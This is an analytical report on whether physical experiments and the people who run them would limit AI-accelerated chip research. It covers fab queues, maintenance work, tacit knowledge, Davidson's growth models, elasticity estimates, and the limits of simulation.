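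Even a scanner whose design is finished takes time to set up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, ASML delivered an EUV scanner to Rapidus in December 2024, and the machine printed its first pattern on April 1, 2025. The production line around it was also new, so installation may not explain the entire three to four months between delivery and first pattern.

### Why wafers spend so long waiting

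Processing takes up less than half of the months a wafer spends in a factory. The largest part is waiting between steps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. A factory then took about 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer, meaning one printed pattern and the steps that go with it. A wafer might spend a minute under the scanner but 45 minutes at the machine, because every wafer in the lot has to finish before any can move on.

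Queues form because the machines are expensive and factories try to keep them busy. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random at one machine and take random amounts of time. The average wait is then u/(1 − u) times the average processing time, where u is the share of time that the machine is busy. This makes the average wait four times the average processing time at 80% use and 19 times at 95%. Real factories have shorter waits because they schedule their work, but their queues also grow sharply as machines approach full use.

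Chip factories ran at more than 95% of capacity during the 2021 chip shortage, according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), although the industry counts anything above 80% as full. Demand for AI chips has since made the most advanced machines scarce again, and Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes acute shortages of 3-nanometre capacity in 2026. Some experiments can run on separate research lines, but those that need a production machine must compete with chip manufacturing for time on it.

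Rapidus says it can avoid much of this delay. According to van Gerven, the company promises to finish a normal 2-nanometre run in 50 days and an urgent one in 15, compared with the usual 120. If an urgent run takes 15 days, about seven-eighths of the usual time is avoidable. Rapidus has not yet shown this in mass production, so the estimate is uncertain.

Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches. Engineers can then adjust how they process a single wafer, inspect it and apply successful changes to later wafers, according to Rapidus (2025). This suits experiments, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, some machines process fewer wafers and production costs more.

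Adding good technicians can shorten these queues when operator delays, faulty setups or broken machines cause some of the waiting. But if a machine is already working all day, another technician can't get more wafers through it.

### Who does what in a chip factory

People rarely need to carry wafers in a modern factory. Semiconductor Engineering describes overhead vehicles that take sealed containers of wafers from machine to machine. A large factory can have several hundred of these vehicles on up to 10 kilometres of rail. Software schedules which lot each machine processes next, and the machine runs the recipe automatically.

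Maintenance still takes a lot of manual work. Semiconductor Digest reports that a typical factory has hundreds of process machines, each of which needs regular, complex maintenance. In an etching machine, for example, technicians clean the chamber and replace parts that the plasma has worn down. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* describes this kind of manual work as labour-intensive and prone to error. Lam's robot can do some of it, but a technician controls the robot. According to Price (2024), in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*, it can both clean the chamber and replace worn parts.

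Maintenance affects experiments as well as production. A machine may etch slightly differently after a technician replaces a part, so engineers have to check it before they can compare new results with old ones. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of a badly fitted part for a flaw in the recipe.

Installing the machines is another large job. An article on factory construction in Semiconductor Digest describes a factory with 2,000 process machines that need an average of 50 connections each, such as gas, water and power, or about 100,000 in total. Most of that work happens once, when a company builds the factory, but a research line also needs new machines installed whenever researchers want to test them.

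Repairs and work on unusual samples and prototypes are the hardest tasks to automate because they vary so much. Machines can prepare routine samples for a microscope, but when a chip fails for an unknown reason, someone may have to remove its packaging, find the fault and expose it without destroying the evidence. Prototype machines often need parts that nobody has fitted before. A research factory therefore probably needs more hands-on work per wafer than a production factory, where the same tasks repeat thousands of times.

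There seems to be no public count of the technicians and engineers who do this work in research factories and at equipment makers. The closest figure is for the transfer of one process. Tom's Hardware reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and that about 80 later returned to Japan to move the process into the new factory and tune it. This figure leaves out the people who install and maintain the machines and includes engineers whose work is mostly cognitive. Still, it suggests that the specialists behind a leading process can number in the dozens or hundreds, so few that a shortage could matter.

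### What AI and robots could each replace

An experiment has four inputs: thinking, hands-on work, machine time and unavoidable waiting. Unavoidable waiting is the time an experiment needs no matter how many people and machines are available. It doesn't include queues, which more machines or better scheduling can shorten. The table gives a rough judgement of what could replace each input.

| Input | Examples | AI now | Capable robots |
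|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Choosing recipes, reading microscope images, finding causes | Could do much of it | Would add little |
| Hands-on work | Cleaning chambers, preparing unusual samples, building prototypes | Can only advise the people who do it | Would replace people |
| Machine time | Etching, printing patterns, taking images | Can avoid wasted runs | Would reduce breakdowns and idle time |
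| Unavoidable waiting | Heating a wafer, growing a film, testing how long a chip lasts | Cannot replace it | Would not replace it |

AI already does some of the control and analysis in etching. *EPreNet* describes systems that adjust settings, detect when a machine's behaviour drifts and predict the shape that a recipe will produce. One such model predicts how far an etched pattern will differ from its intended size, with an average error below 15%. That could help engineers rule out bad recipes, but they would still have to measure the final result, because advanced chips have features only nanometres wide.

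The evidence that AI can take over all of this thinking is weaker than it is for circuit design. In the etching game, three kinds of search algorithm started with no knowledge of chemistry, plasma or the process itself, and only 13 of their 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. But that experiment is from 2023, and today's language models have learned a great deal about chemistry and plasma from published research, so AI can probably do better now. The models probably still lack the unpublished data that chipmakers and equipment makers have built up over decades.

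Capable robots would help most where wafers or machines are waiting for a person. They could work through the night, prepare more samples and repair a machine as soon as it fails. They would not make etching faster or provide more machines.

Reliability tests involve unavoidable waiting. A common test runs chips at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. These conditions already compress years of normal use into those weeks, and harsher ones could cause failures that would never happen in a customer's computer. Testing more chips at once doesn't produce the result any sooner. AI might learn to predict the outcome from the first few days, but it would need data from many completed tests to do so reliably.

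### Why experience is hard to hand over

Some of the skill in these experiments is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and seldom write down. A technician might recognise a failing pump by its sound, or know how a seal should feel when in place. An engineer might suspect a particular gas valve because a similar fault appeared on another machine years ago. Davidson and colleagues expect this kind of knowledge to delay the automation of chip technology.

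The etching game gives a rough measure of how much experience helps. Three senior engineers, with more than seven years of experience, spent about half as much as three junior engineers, with less than one year, to make the same progress. All six had PhDs in the physical sciences, so formal education does not explain the difference, but the sample is very small.

Nobody in the game touched a machine, so the senior engineers' advantage came from cognitive labour. They were better at deciding which recipes to try. AI could learn some of this judgement from records of past experiments, if companies have kept the failures as well as the successes. Manual skill leaves fewer records. A factory's database may show that a technician replaced a part and that the machine worked afterwards, but not how the technician replaced it.

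The Rapidus project suggests that documents alone are not enough to transfer a process. IBM had announced its 2-nanometre process before the partnership began, yet Rapidus sent its engineers to Albany in 2023 and 2024 to learn it alongside IBM's staff. Tacit knowledge may not be the only reason they went, though, because Rapidus was a new company that had to train its workforce anyway, and its engineers also had to adapt the process to a different factory.

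Newly trained technicians could do routine maintenance because it has written procedures. But when a fault is unfamiliar, they may not know which details to report, so even an AI system with excellent knowledge of etching could give them poor advice. Cameras and sensors would let the system observe the machine directly. They could also record how experienced technicians work, which would later help train people and robots. Companies would have to start recording while those technicians are still doing the work.

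## What happens to hardware progress if only people can run the experiments?

If AI takes over all the thinking in chip research while the supply of physical experiments stays the same, hardware progress should speed up at first. Whether it keeps speeding up depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments. If it substitutes well, progress could accelerate until it nears physical limits. If it substitutes poorly, the fixed supply of experiments soon limits the pace of research, and progress could fall back to its old rate in about ten years and keep slowing after that. Nobody seems to have measured how well thinking substitutes for experiments in chip research, and the evidence from other fields conflicts.

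### A model in which thinking can always compensate

The most detailed model of how AI would change hardware research comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Tom Davidson also co-wrote the Forethought essay on the three feedback loops. In his basic equation, two inputs combine to produce research:

research input = K<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>1−α</sup>

C is the amount of AI thinking and K is the amount of physical input. K mainly stands for machines and equipment, but Davidson suggests also counting non-cognitive labour, so it includes the work of experimenters. The exponent α is the physical share, the weight in hardware research of inputs that AI thinking cannot replace. Davidson's best guess for α is 0.3.

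Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. With K fixed, 1% more thinking raises research input by about (1 − α)%, no matter how much thinking there already is. If α is 0.3, ten times as much thinking multiplies research input by 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 5, and a thousand times as much multiplies it by about 126.

The model also needs a link from research to better chips. Davidson uses the returns to research, r, which is the number of times hardware performance per dollar doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research done so far, not just this year's. His condition for accelerating progress follows in five steps:

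1. Call cumulative input Q and performance per dollar H. By the definition of r, H is proportional to Q<sup>r</sup>.
2. A fixed budget buys computing power in proportion to H. If AI software stays the same, the amount of AI thinking, C, is therefore proportional to H too.
3. With K fixed, each year's research input is proportional to C<sup>1−α</sup>, and so to Q<sup>r(1−α)</sup>.
4. The growth rate of Q is each year's input divided by Q, which is proportional to Q<sup>r(1−α)−1</sup>.
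5. This growth rate rises as research accumulates if r(1 − α) is greater than 1, and falls if it is less than 1.

With r at about 5 and α at 0.3, r(1 − α) is 3.5, well above the threshold. In an illustrative calculation (not Davidson's) using these values, each doubling of performance takes about 15% more research than the last. But the previous doubling has raised yearly research input by 62%, so the next one takes only about 71% as long. If one doubling took two years, the next would take 17 months and the one after that a year.

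Taken literally, this would lead to infinite performance in less than seven years. Davidson avoids that result by assuming r falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits. He also expects the time needed to print new chips to slow the process.

In this model, a shortage of experiments weakens acceleration but rarely prevents it. With r at 5, the condition for acceleration holds for any physical share below 0.8. The model is a weak test of the idea that experimenters limit progress, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experimenters.

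AI can matter while people still do part of the thinking. During that period, Davidson divides the weight of 0.7 between human and AI thinking according to the share of cognitive tasks AI has automated. If the computing power available for AI grows by about 100% a year, automating a quarter of the tasks adds 100% × 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5 percentage points, to the annual growth of research input. That is slightly more than the 17% a year by which he expects spending on people and equipment to grow once investors recognise AI's potential.

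### Where the numbers come from

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth of performance per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending, adjusted for inflation. The result depends on the period:

| Period | r | Yearly growth in FLOP/$ | Yearly growth in cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |
| All chips, 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All chips, 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
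| All chips, 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |

He uses the GPU figure because GPUs are the chips that matter most for AI. These are continuous growth rates, so 35% a year means doubling about every two years.

The spending data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is growth of about 7% a year over roughly four decades. Transistor numbers grew about 35% a year over the same period, which again gives an r of about 5.

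The 18-fold increase is consistent with such a high r. Each unit of research has brought a large gain, and the industry has needed ever more research to keep up the pace. If research input stopped growing, progress would slow. But Bloom and his colleagues measured research as a whole, so their data can't show whether more thinking would have had the same effect without more experiments.

The estimate of α is weaker. Davidson bases it on how research budgets generally divide between labour and capital. Labour receives about 65%, or up to 90% depending on how he classifies some costs. These figures aren't specific to chips, and the labour share includes the pay of people who do hands-on work. If labour received 70% of the budget and a quarter of that went to experimenters, α would be nearly 0.48 instead of 0.3. That split is hypothetical, because chip companies don't publish the real one.

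In their 2025 research note, Davidson and colleagues started from the same r and adjusted it several times:

- They assumed that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces r from 5 to 3.
- Better chips make it possible to train more capable AI as well as to run more copies of it. They guessed that this roughly doubles r, to 6.
- The easiest improvements come first, so r should fall over time, perhaps to 4.
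- Experts think the current approach to making chips is nearing fundamental limits. They lowered r again for this reason, without giving a number, but still expected it to be comfortably above 1.

This is how they arrived at their estimate of roughly 65% for the chip technology loop.

The first adjustment, multiplying r by 60%, matters most for the question of who runs the experiments. It is the same as calculating r(1 − α) with α at 0.4, and it assumes that thinking keeps its 60% weight even when AI makes it thousands of times more abundant. If that weight falls as thinking becomes more abundant, an r of 4 today is a poor guide to r a few years later.

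### A model with a ceiling

A CES function allows for this possibility. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", where the elasticity measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. The formula is:

research input = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)C<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are poor substitutes.

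When ρ is negative, research input has a ceiling. As AI thinking (C) grows without limit, C<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero and the second term disappears, leaving [αK<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, which equals α<sup>1/ρ</sup> × K. Research input can approach this level but can't exceed it unless K grows.

When ρ is −1, research behaves like a project that spends seven months on thinking and three on experiments, one after the other. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes three months, so research is 3.3 times as fast. More thinking then helps only if it shortens the experiments or reduces how many the project needs.

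The table shows how much research input rises when K stays at 1, α is 0.3 and thinking increases from 1.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 5.0 | 126 | None |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 31 | 123 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 11 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The rows are fairly close when thinking increases tenfold, but they differ by a factor of almost 40 when it increases a thousandfold. The ceiling is also very sensitive to ρ. Thinking is a poor substitute for experiments at an elasticity of either 0.8 or 0.5, but research can go up to 123 times as fast at 0.8 and only 3.3 times as fast at 0.5.

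Davidson's full simulation uses a CES function rather than the simpler Cobb–Douglas one. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he says even unlimited AI could not push research beyond a certain rate without more equipment. His "wild guess" is that the ceiling for hardware research is about 100 times the original rate, compared with about 6 times for total economic output. With α at 0.3, a 100-fold ceiling corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26.

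The ceiling in Davidson's simulation is high enough to have little effect at first. In his median results, performance per dollar doubles about every three years when AI is a decade away from being able to do all cognitive work, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every four months when it is one year away. An advanced wafer can spend four months in the factory, so the last figure is hard to reconcile with a process that depends on testing finished wafers. Davidson warns that the need for physical experiments might hold hardware progress back.

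The ceiling also changes the condition for acceleration by replacing the constant weight 1 − α with the current weight of thinking in research, which is (1 − α)C<sup>ρ</sup> divided by αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)C<sup>ρ</sup>. This weight starts at 0.7 and falls as thinking becomes abundant. With r at 5, progress stops accelerating once the weight falls below 0.2. That happens when thinking has grown by a factor of about 9 if ρ is −1, 87 if ρ is −0.5, and 7,600 if ρ is −0.25.

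A ninefold increase is small for AI, because companies can run copies of it on as many chips as they can buy. So if ρ is close to −1, the chip technology loop would stop accelerating almost as soon as AI took over the thinking. The 65% estimate depends heavily on ρ being closer to zero.

All these ceilings assume that K stays fixed, but some of the engineers whom AI replaces could become experimenters. Davidson's summary includes a formula for this case. If AI automated 70% of the work, the people who did it could move to the 30% that AI can't do, which would raise the labour on those tasks 3.3-fold. With ρ at −0.5, the ceiling would rise from 11 to 37 times the original rate. This is too optimistic for chip research, because K also includes machines, and a circuit designer would need time to retrain as an etching specialist.

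### What the ceiling does to progress over time

A ceiling on yearly research doesn't stop progress, since the industry keeps learning from each experiment. But a constant amount of research adds a smaller percentage each year to what researchers already know. The following example, which is an illustration and not a published forecast, assumes that cumulative research had been growing by 7% a year, that r is 5, and that research input jumps to the 3.3-fold ceiling and stays there.

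1. Before the jump, performance per dollar grows by 5 × 7%, or 35% a year, and doubles about every two years.
2. Set cumulative research at the time of the jump to 1. Growth of 7% a year means that yearly research input is 0.07.
3. The jump raises yearly input to 0.07 × 3.33, or 0.233. It stays there because experiments are fixed and further thinking adds almost nothing.
4. After t years, cumulative research is 1 + 0.233t, so its growth rate is 0.233/(1 + 0.233t).
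5. At the start, this rate is 23.3%. Performance per dollar grows by 5 × 23.3%, or 117% a year, and doubles about every seven months.
6. The growth rate is back to 7% when 1 + 0.233t equals 3.33, which happens after ten years.

| Years after the jump | Doubling time at the current rate | Performance per dollar with fixed experiments | Performance per dollar on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 1 | 1 |
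| 5 | 15 months | 48 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 months | 410 | 33 |
| 20 | 40 months | 5,800 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 57 months | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Hardware improves unusually fast in the first decade, and by the end of it a dollar buys about 12 times as much computing as it would have on the old trend. Progress then falls below the old rate, but the old trend takes almost 30 years to catch up. That trend assumes that people would have kept expanding chip research by 7% a year for three decades, which would have been hard.

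Progress returns to its old rate after (1 − 1/m)/g years, where m is the size of the jump and g is the earlier annual growth rate of cumulative research. This takes 13 years with growth of 5.4%, as in Davidson's GPU data. With growth of 15% it takes less than five years, because progress falls back to a faster old rate sooner. The size of the jump matters little. Even after a 100-fold jump, progress returns to the old rate in 14 years when g is 7%.

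How much progress happens before then does depend on the jump. With the 3.3-fold ceiling, a thousandfold gain in performance per dollar takes about 13 years, compared with 20 on the old trend. With Davidson's 100-fold ceiling, it would take five months, which is barely enough time for one full-length run at an advanced factory. The formula clearly doesn't hold at that speed, and generation time would limit progress instead.

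The example makes several other simplifications. Thinking would become abundant over some years, not overnight, which would make the initial boom weaker and later. A falling r would also shorten the boom. Performance per dollar also depends on chip prices, and therefore on how many chips factories can make, which the model leaves out.

In the long run, the rate of progress depends on how fast the supply of experiments, K, grows. Near the ceiling, research input is a fixed multiple of K. If K grows by 3% a year, so does yearly research input, and the growth rate of cumulative research gradually settles at 3%. Performance per dollar then grows by r × 3%, or 15% a year, and doubles every 4.6 years. To sustain the old rate of 35% a year, K would have to grow by 7% a year.

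In a stall, hardware progress would therefore run at r times the growth rate of experiments, however much thinking AI added. The stall would be severe only if the supply of experiments grew slowly. If experiments grew by 17% a year, as Davidson forecasts for research spending, hardware progress would run at 85% a year, a doubling about every ten months. He based that forecast partly on the research budgets of ASML and NVIDIA, which grew by 17% and 19% a year between 2016 and 2021. TSMC's grew by only 4% to 5%. TSMC's research depends much more on physical experiments than NVIDIA's does, so its slower growth may be the better guide.

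### How well does thinking replace experiments?

The closest attempt to measure the elasticity concerns AI research, where the experiments run on computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, so the companies should have greatly increased computing per employee if the two inputs are good substitutes, and changed the ratio little if they are poor ones.

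The simplest version of Whitfill and Wu's model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers can easily replace each other. They then tried a version in which companies need experiments close to the size of their largest AI models. As those AI models grow, each experiment takes more computing, so experiments become more expensive even though computing gets cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking without more experiments would bring no progress.

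The data are too limited to decide between these results. They consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They also had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They consider the data for the simple version better, but point out that if that version were right, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer.

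Whitfill and Wu's theory is more useful here than their estimates. They derive separate conditions for an AI research explosion when the elasticity is above, equal to and below 1. When it equals 1 and doubling both inputs together doubles the speed of research, their condition is Davidson's r(1 − α) > 1 in different notation. When it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as technology improves that even a constant number of human researchers would cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. For chips, Bloom and his colleagues describe a history in which ideas have become harder to find.

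Chip experiments seem closer to the version with an elasticity near zero. Each process generation has needed more steps and more expensive masks, so an experiment at the leading edge costs more than it used to. But chip researchers can also use short loops and small test circuits, just as AI researchers can test an idea on a small model. We can't tell from the analogy how much these help. Chip experiments are also slower to scale up, because a new lithography machine takes months to install, while an AI company can rent more computing power within days.

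*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the estimates inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

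Asking managers about a doubling would reveal little about a ceiling, though. With α at 0.3, doubling the thinking raises research input by 62% in the Cobb–Douglas formula and by 54% in the CES formula with ρ at −1, and few managers could tell the difference. Asking about a tenfold increase would reveal more, since the formulas multiply research input by 5.0 and 2.7, but few managers have experienced one. Past data on chip research also reveal little about a ceiling, because thinking and experiments have grown together.

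Evidence from the wider economy suggests that bottlenecks are common. The economist Charles Jones and a co-author describe production as a chain of tasks limited by its "weak links", the essential tasks that are slow to improve. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at their historical rate, about 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did.

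If chip research works the same way, ever better AI thinking would bring limited gains until machines also did the hands-on tasks. But this calculation covers whole industries over seven decades, and research may be more flexible than production. Better design can't remove a car's need for four wheels, but a good researcher can sometimes skip an experiment by predicting its result. Better thinking saved the senior engineers in Lam Research's etching game about half the cost of their experiments, but one small test can't show whether much better thinking would save 90% or 99%.

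Three important quantities seem to have no published estimates for chip research as a whole: the physical share, with experimenters' pay separated from that of other staff; how fast the number of physical experiments has been growing; and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. The elasticity is the most important, because a value close to 0.8 would make the ceiling nearly irrelevant for years, while a value of 0.5 would make it the main limit on hardware progress.

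If only people can run the experiments, a ceiling on hardware progress anywhere from 3 to 100 times the original rate fits what is known. Thinking surely replaces some experiments, so assuming each project needs a fixed number of experiments is too pessimistic. But the Cobb–Douglas formula implies that one experiment and enough thought could replace any number of experiments, which is hard to believe for something like a 1,000-hour reliability test.

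### Feedback from other technologies and the economy

AI software might improve quickly even if hardware stalls, and a richer economy could pay for more chip experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research at once. In the model, progress in one field can make research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

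The model by Cunningham and colleagues includes, for each pair of technologies, the percentage by which a 1% improvement in one raises the yearly progress of the other. These percentages form a table, or matrix, and progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of its overall strength, is greater than 1.

A stall in hardware could slow software too, because improvements in each can speed up the other. As a made-up example, suppose a 1% improvement in either technology raises its own yearly progress by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. When both improve together, the total effect on each is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, and progress accelerates. If hardware stalled, software would lose the 0.5 that comes from hardware improvements and could no longer sustain its acceleration.

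In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. As in the hardware-only model, this can't literally happen, but it means growth would keep accelerating until some limit outside the model stopped it. The result suggests that the world could change very quickly even if people still did almost all the hands-on work in chip research.

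Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. They call this calculation rough and say the effect has been growing, so it could pass the threshold soon. The calculation covers software research and includes no physical experiments.

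In their 2026 model, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This is probably because, as in the weak-links calculation, a task stops being a bottleneck when machines take it over. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens when machines can't take over a task, using the example of an AI system that needs two algorithms. If AI can improve only one of them, progress comes in a spurt and then stalls as the other takes up nearly all of the computing cost.

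For chips, automation may not advance fast enough to meet this condition, because the tasks left over would be hands-on ones that AI cannot take over by thinking better. Until robots can do them, the model's economic feedback could still raise the ceiling, because revenue from AI could pay for more experimenters and equipment. K, which is fixed in the ten-year example, would then grow at a rate that depends on how fast companies can train people and install machines.

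## Can simulation and better-chosen experiments reduce the need for physical ones?

Engineers can get more progress out of each physical experiment in two ways. They can simulate an experiment and skip the real one if they trust the prediction, or they can choose experiments they will learn more from. Both methods work best near conditions that engineers have already measured, so the need for physical experiments may fall a lot for refinements of existing processes but much less for new materials and transistors.

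### What engineers simulate

Engineers use separate simulations for atoms, devices, process steps and whole factories, because no computer could follow every atom in a wafer.

Atomic simulations show, for example, what happens when a plasma ion hits a surface. The most reliable methods calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but they are too slow for more than a small group of atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a faster substitute. Researchers run quantum calculations on many small arrangements of atoms, then train a neural network on the results to predict the energy of any arrangement. The forces follow from how the energy changes when an atom moves. *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching* (2025) uses such networks to study when plasma ions remove material from a surface and when they add to it.

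Device simulations predict how a transistor will behave. The standard software, TCAD (technology computer-aided design), divides the transistor into small cells and solves equations for the movement of electrons between them. It produces a curve of current against voltage, which engineers can compare with measurements on a real transistor.

Process simulations predict the shape that a manufacturing step leaves on the wafer. For their game at Lam Research, Kanarik and colleagues built an etching simulator that converts 11 machine settings into about a dozen physical quantities, such as the number of ions that reach the wafer. It then calculates how many particles hit each point on the surface, accounting for those that the walls of the hole block. It moves the surface by the amount etched and repeats the calculation. Each simulation takes less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores.

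Factory simulations follow batches of wafers through queues, machines and breakdowns. They can help a manufacturer shorten waiting times, but they don't predict whether a new recipe will work. Factories also use "virtual metrology", which estimates the result of a step from the machine's sensor readings, so that they have fewer wafers to measure.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* that manufacturers could combine such tools to do most of their exploration on computers and keep real wafers for calibration and final checks. They give examples from devices, process steps and packaging, but do not say how many wafers this would save.

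### Why simulations fail on new materials

Every process simulation contains constants that nobody can calculate exactly, such as the chance that a particle sticks when it hits a surface. Engineers calibrate the simulation by processing real wafers, measuring them and adjusting the constants until the simulated results match the measurements. For their simulator, Lam's researchers used established physical laws where they could, filled the gaps with published and proprietary measurements, and adjusted it until it reproduced the general pattern of real data on deep holes. Co-author Richard Gottscho concedes in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, an abstract for a talk to the American Physical Society, that the simulator "is not precisely predictive".

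Calibration is a poor guide to untested conditions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a machine etches 60 nanometres a minute at 1 kilowatt of power and 90 at 2 kilowatts. A straight line fits both measurements, and so does a curve that gradually levels off, 180 × power/(2 + power). At 1.5 kilowatts, the line predicts 75 nanometres a minute and the curve 77, so it hardly matters which is right. At 6 kilowatts, the line predicts 210 and the curve only 135. More thinking might suggest which is more plausible, but one experiment at high power would settle it.

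A new material or gas causes a similar problem, because it changes the constants and may add reactions that the simulation leaves out. Machine learning doesn't avoid this. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab*, clean data on each new stack of materials are scarce, so algorithms tend to memorise the few examples they have instead of finding a general rule.

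Atomic simulations also become less accurate outside the range of their training data. *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential* (2026) describes earlier tests in which three general-purpose models consistently underestimated energies and forces at surfaces, at defects and along the paths atoms take between sites. If a model underestimates the energy needed to move an atom, the simulated atoms move too easily. These errors matter for chipmaking, which consists largely of changing surfaces and controlling defects.

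*A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports a more dramatic failure in simulations of plasma etching. One general-purpose model had small average errors on test impacts. But when two atoms came closer than about 0.08 nanometres, their calculated energy suddenly dropped, so they attracted each other when they should have strongly repelled each other. The test impacts were too gentle to expose this fault, but ions in real etching machines hit much harder.

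Better training data may do more to fix such errors than better neural networks. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) compares 19 models on 36,718 surface structures and suggests that training data matters more than model design on unfamiliar tasks. According to *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026), the usual remedy is to train a general model further on data from the new domain.

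These data come from quantum calculations, which AI can run without an experimenter. Abundant AI thinking and computing power could therefore help most with atomic simulation. But the quantum calculations are approximations, and they can't determine which particles reach the wafer in a particular machine or at what energy, so someone has to measure that.

### Has AI made simulation more useful?

AI has made some simulations much faster, but evidence that this has saved physical experiments is hard to find. For example, *EPreNet* trained a neural network to predict how an etched trench will develop. It used 918 simulated etches, 734 for training and the rest for testing. A conventional simulator took about 1,300 seconds to simulate each etch, while the network takes 39 milliseconds to predict one image of the trench.

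This comparison exaggerates the saving. In its standard form, the network needs ten images from the first half of an etch to predict ten from the second half. If the conventional simulator produces those first images, it still takes about 650 seconds, so the total time falls by only about half. The network can also start from a single image, which would eliminate nearly all of the simulation time. It then predicts depth about as accurately as before, but its average error in wall angle rises from 1.4 to 3 degrees.

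The reported depth error is 32 nanometres, or 1.6%, apparently of the height of the whole image. It would be more than 4% of a typical final depth of about 720 nanometres. The average error in the width at the bottom is 29 nanometres, which is larger than the smallest features on an advanced chip. All these errors are relative to the simulator used to train the network. On microscope images from two real etches, the errors in depth and bottom width were between 1.6 and 5 times as large, measured in pixels. The network has also been trained on only one material, silicon dioxide, and one mixture of gases.

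A faster copy of a simulator has the same errors as the original. Its speed does help with calibration, because engineers can try many more values for unknown constants and see which fit real measurements. Speed also allows larger simulations. *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need* (2026) compresses a general atomic model so that it can simulate large regions where two semiconductor materials meet. But Chen and colleagues say a lack of shared benchmarks, datasets and scalable solvers still holds back AI that combines data with physical laws.

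None of these studies reports how many physical runs its simulation replaced. To measure that, a company would have to develop similar processes with and without the simulation and count the wafers each one used. Companies may have done this privately.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

Bayesian optimisation is the standard method for choosing experiments when each one is expensive. The applied mathematician Harold Kushner introduced its main components in the 1960s, according to *A Guide to Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering*. It works as follows:

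1. Run a few experiments to start with.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. The model predicts the result of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Give each untested recipe a score that rewards both a good prediction and high uncertainty.
4. Run the recipe with the best score.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until a recipe meets the target or the money runs out.

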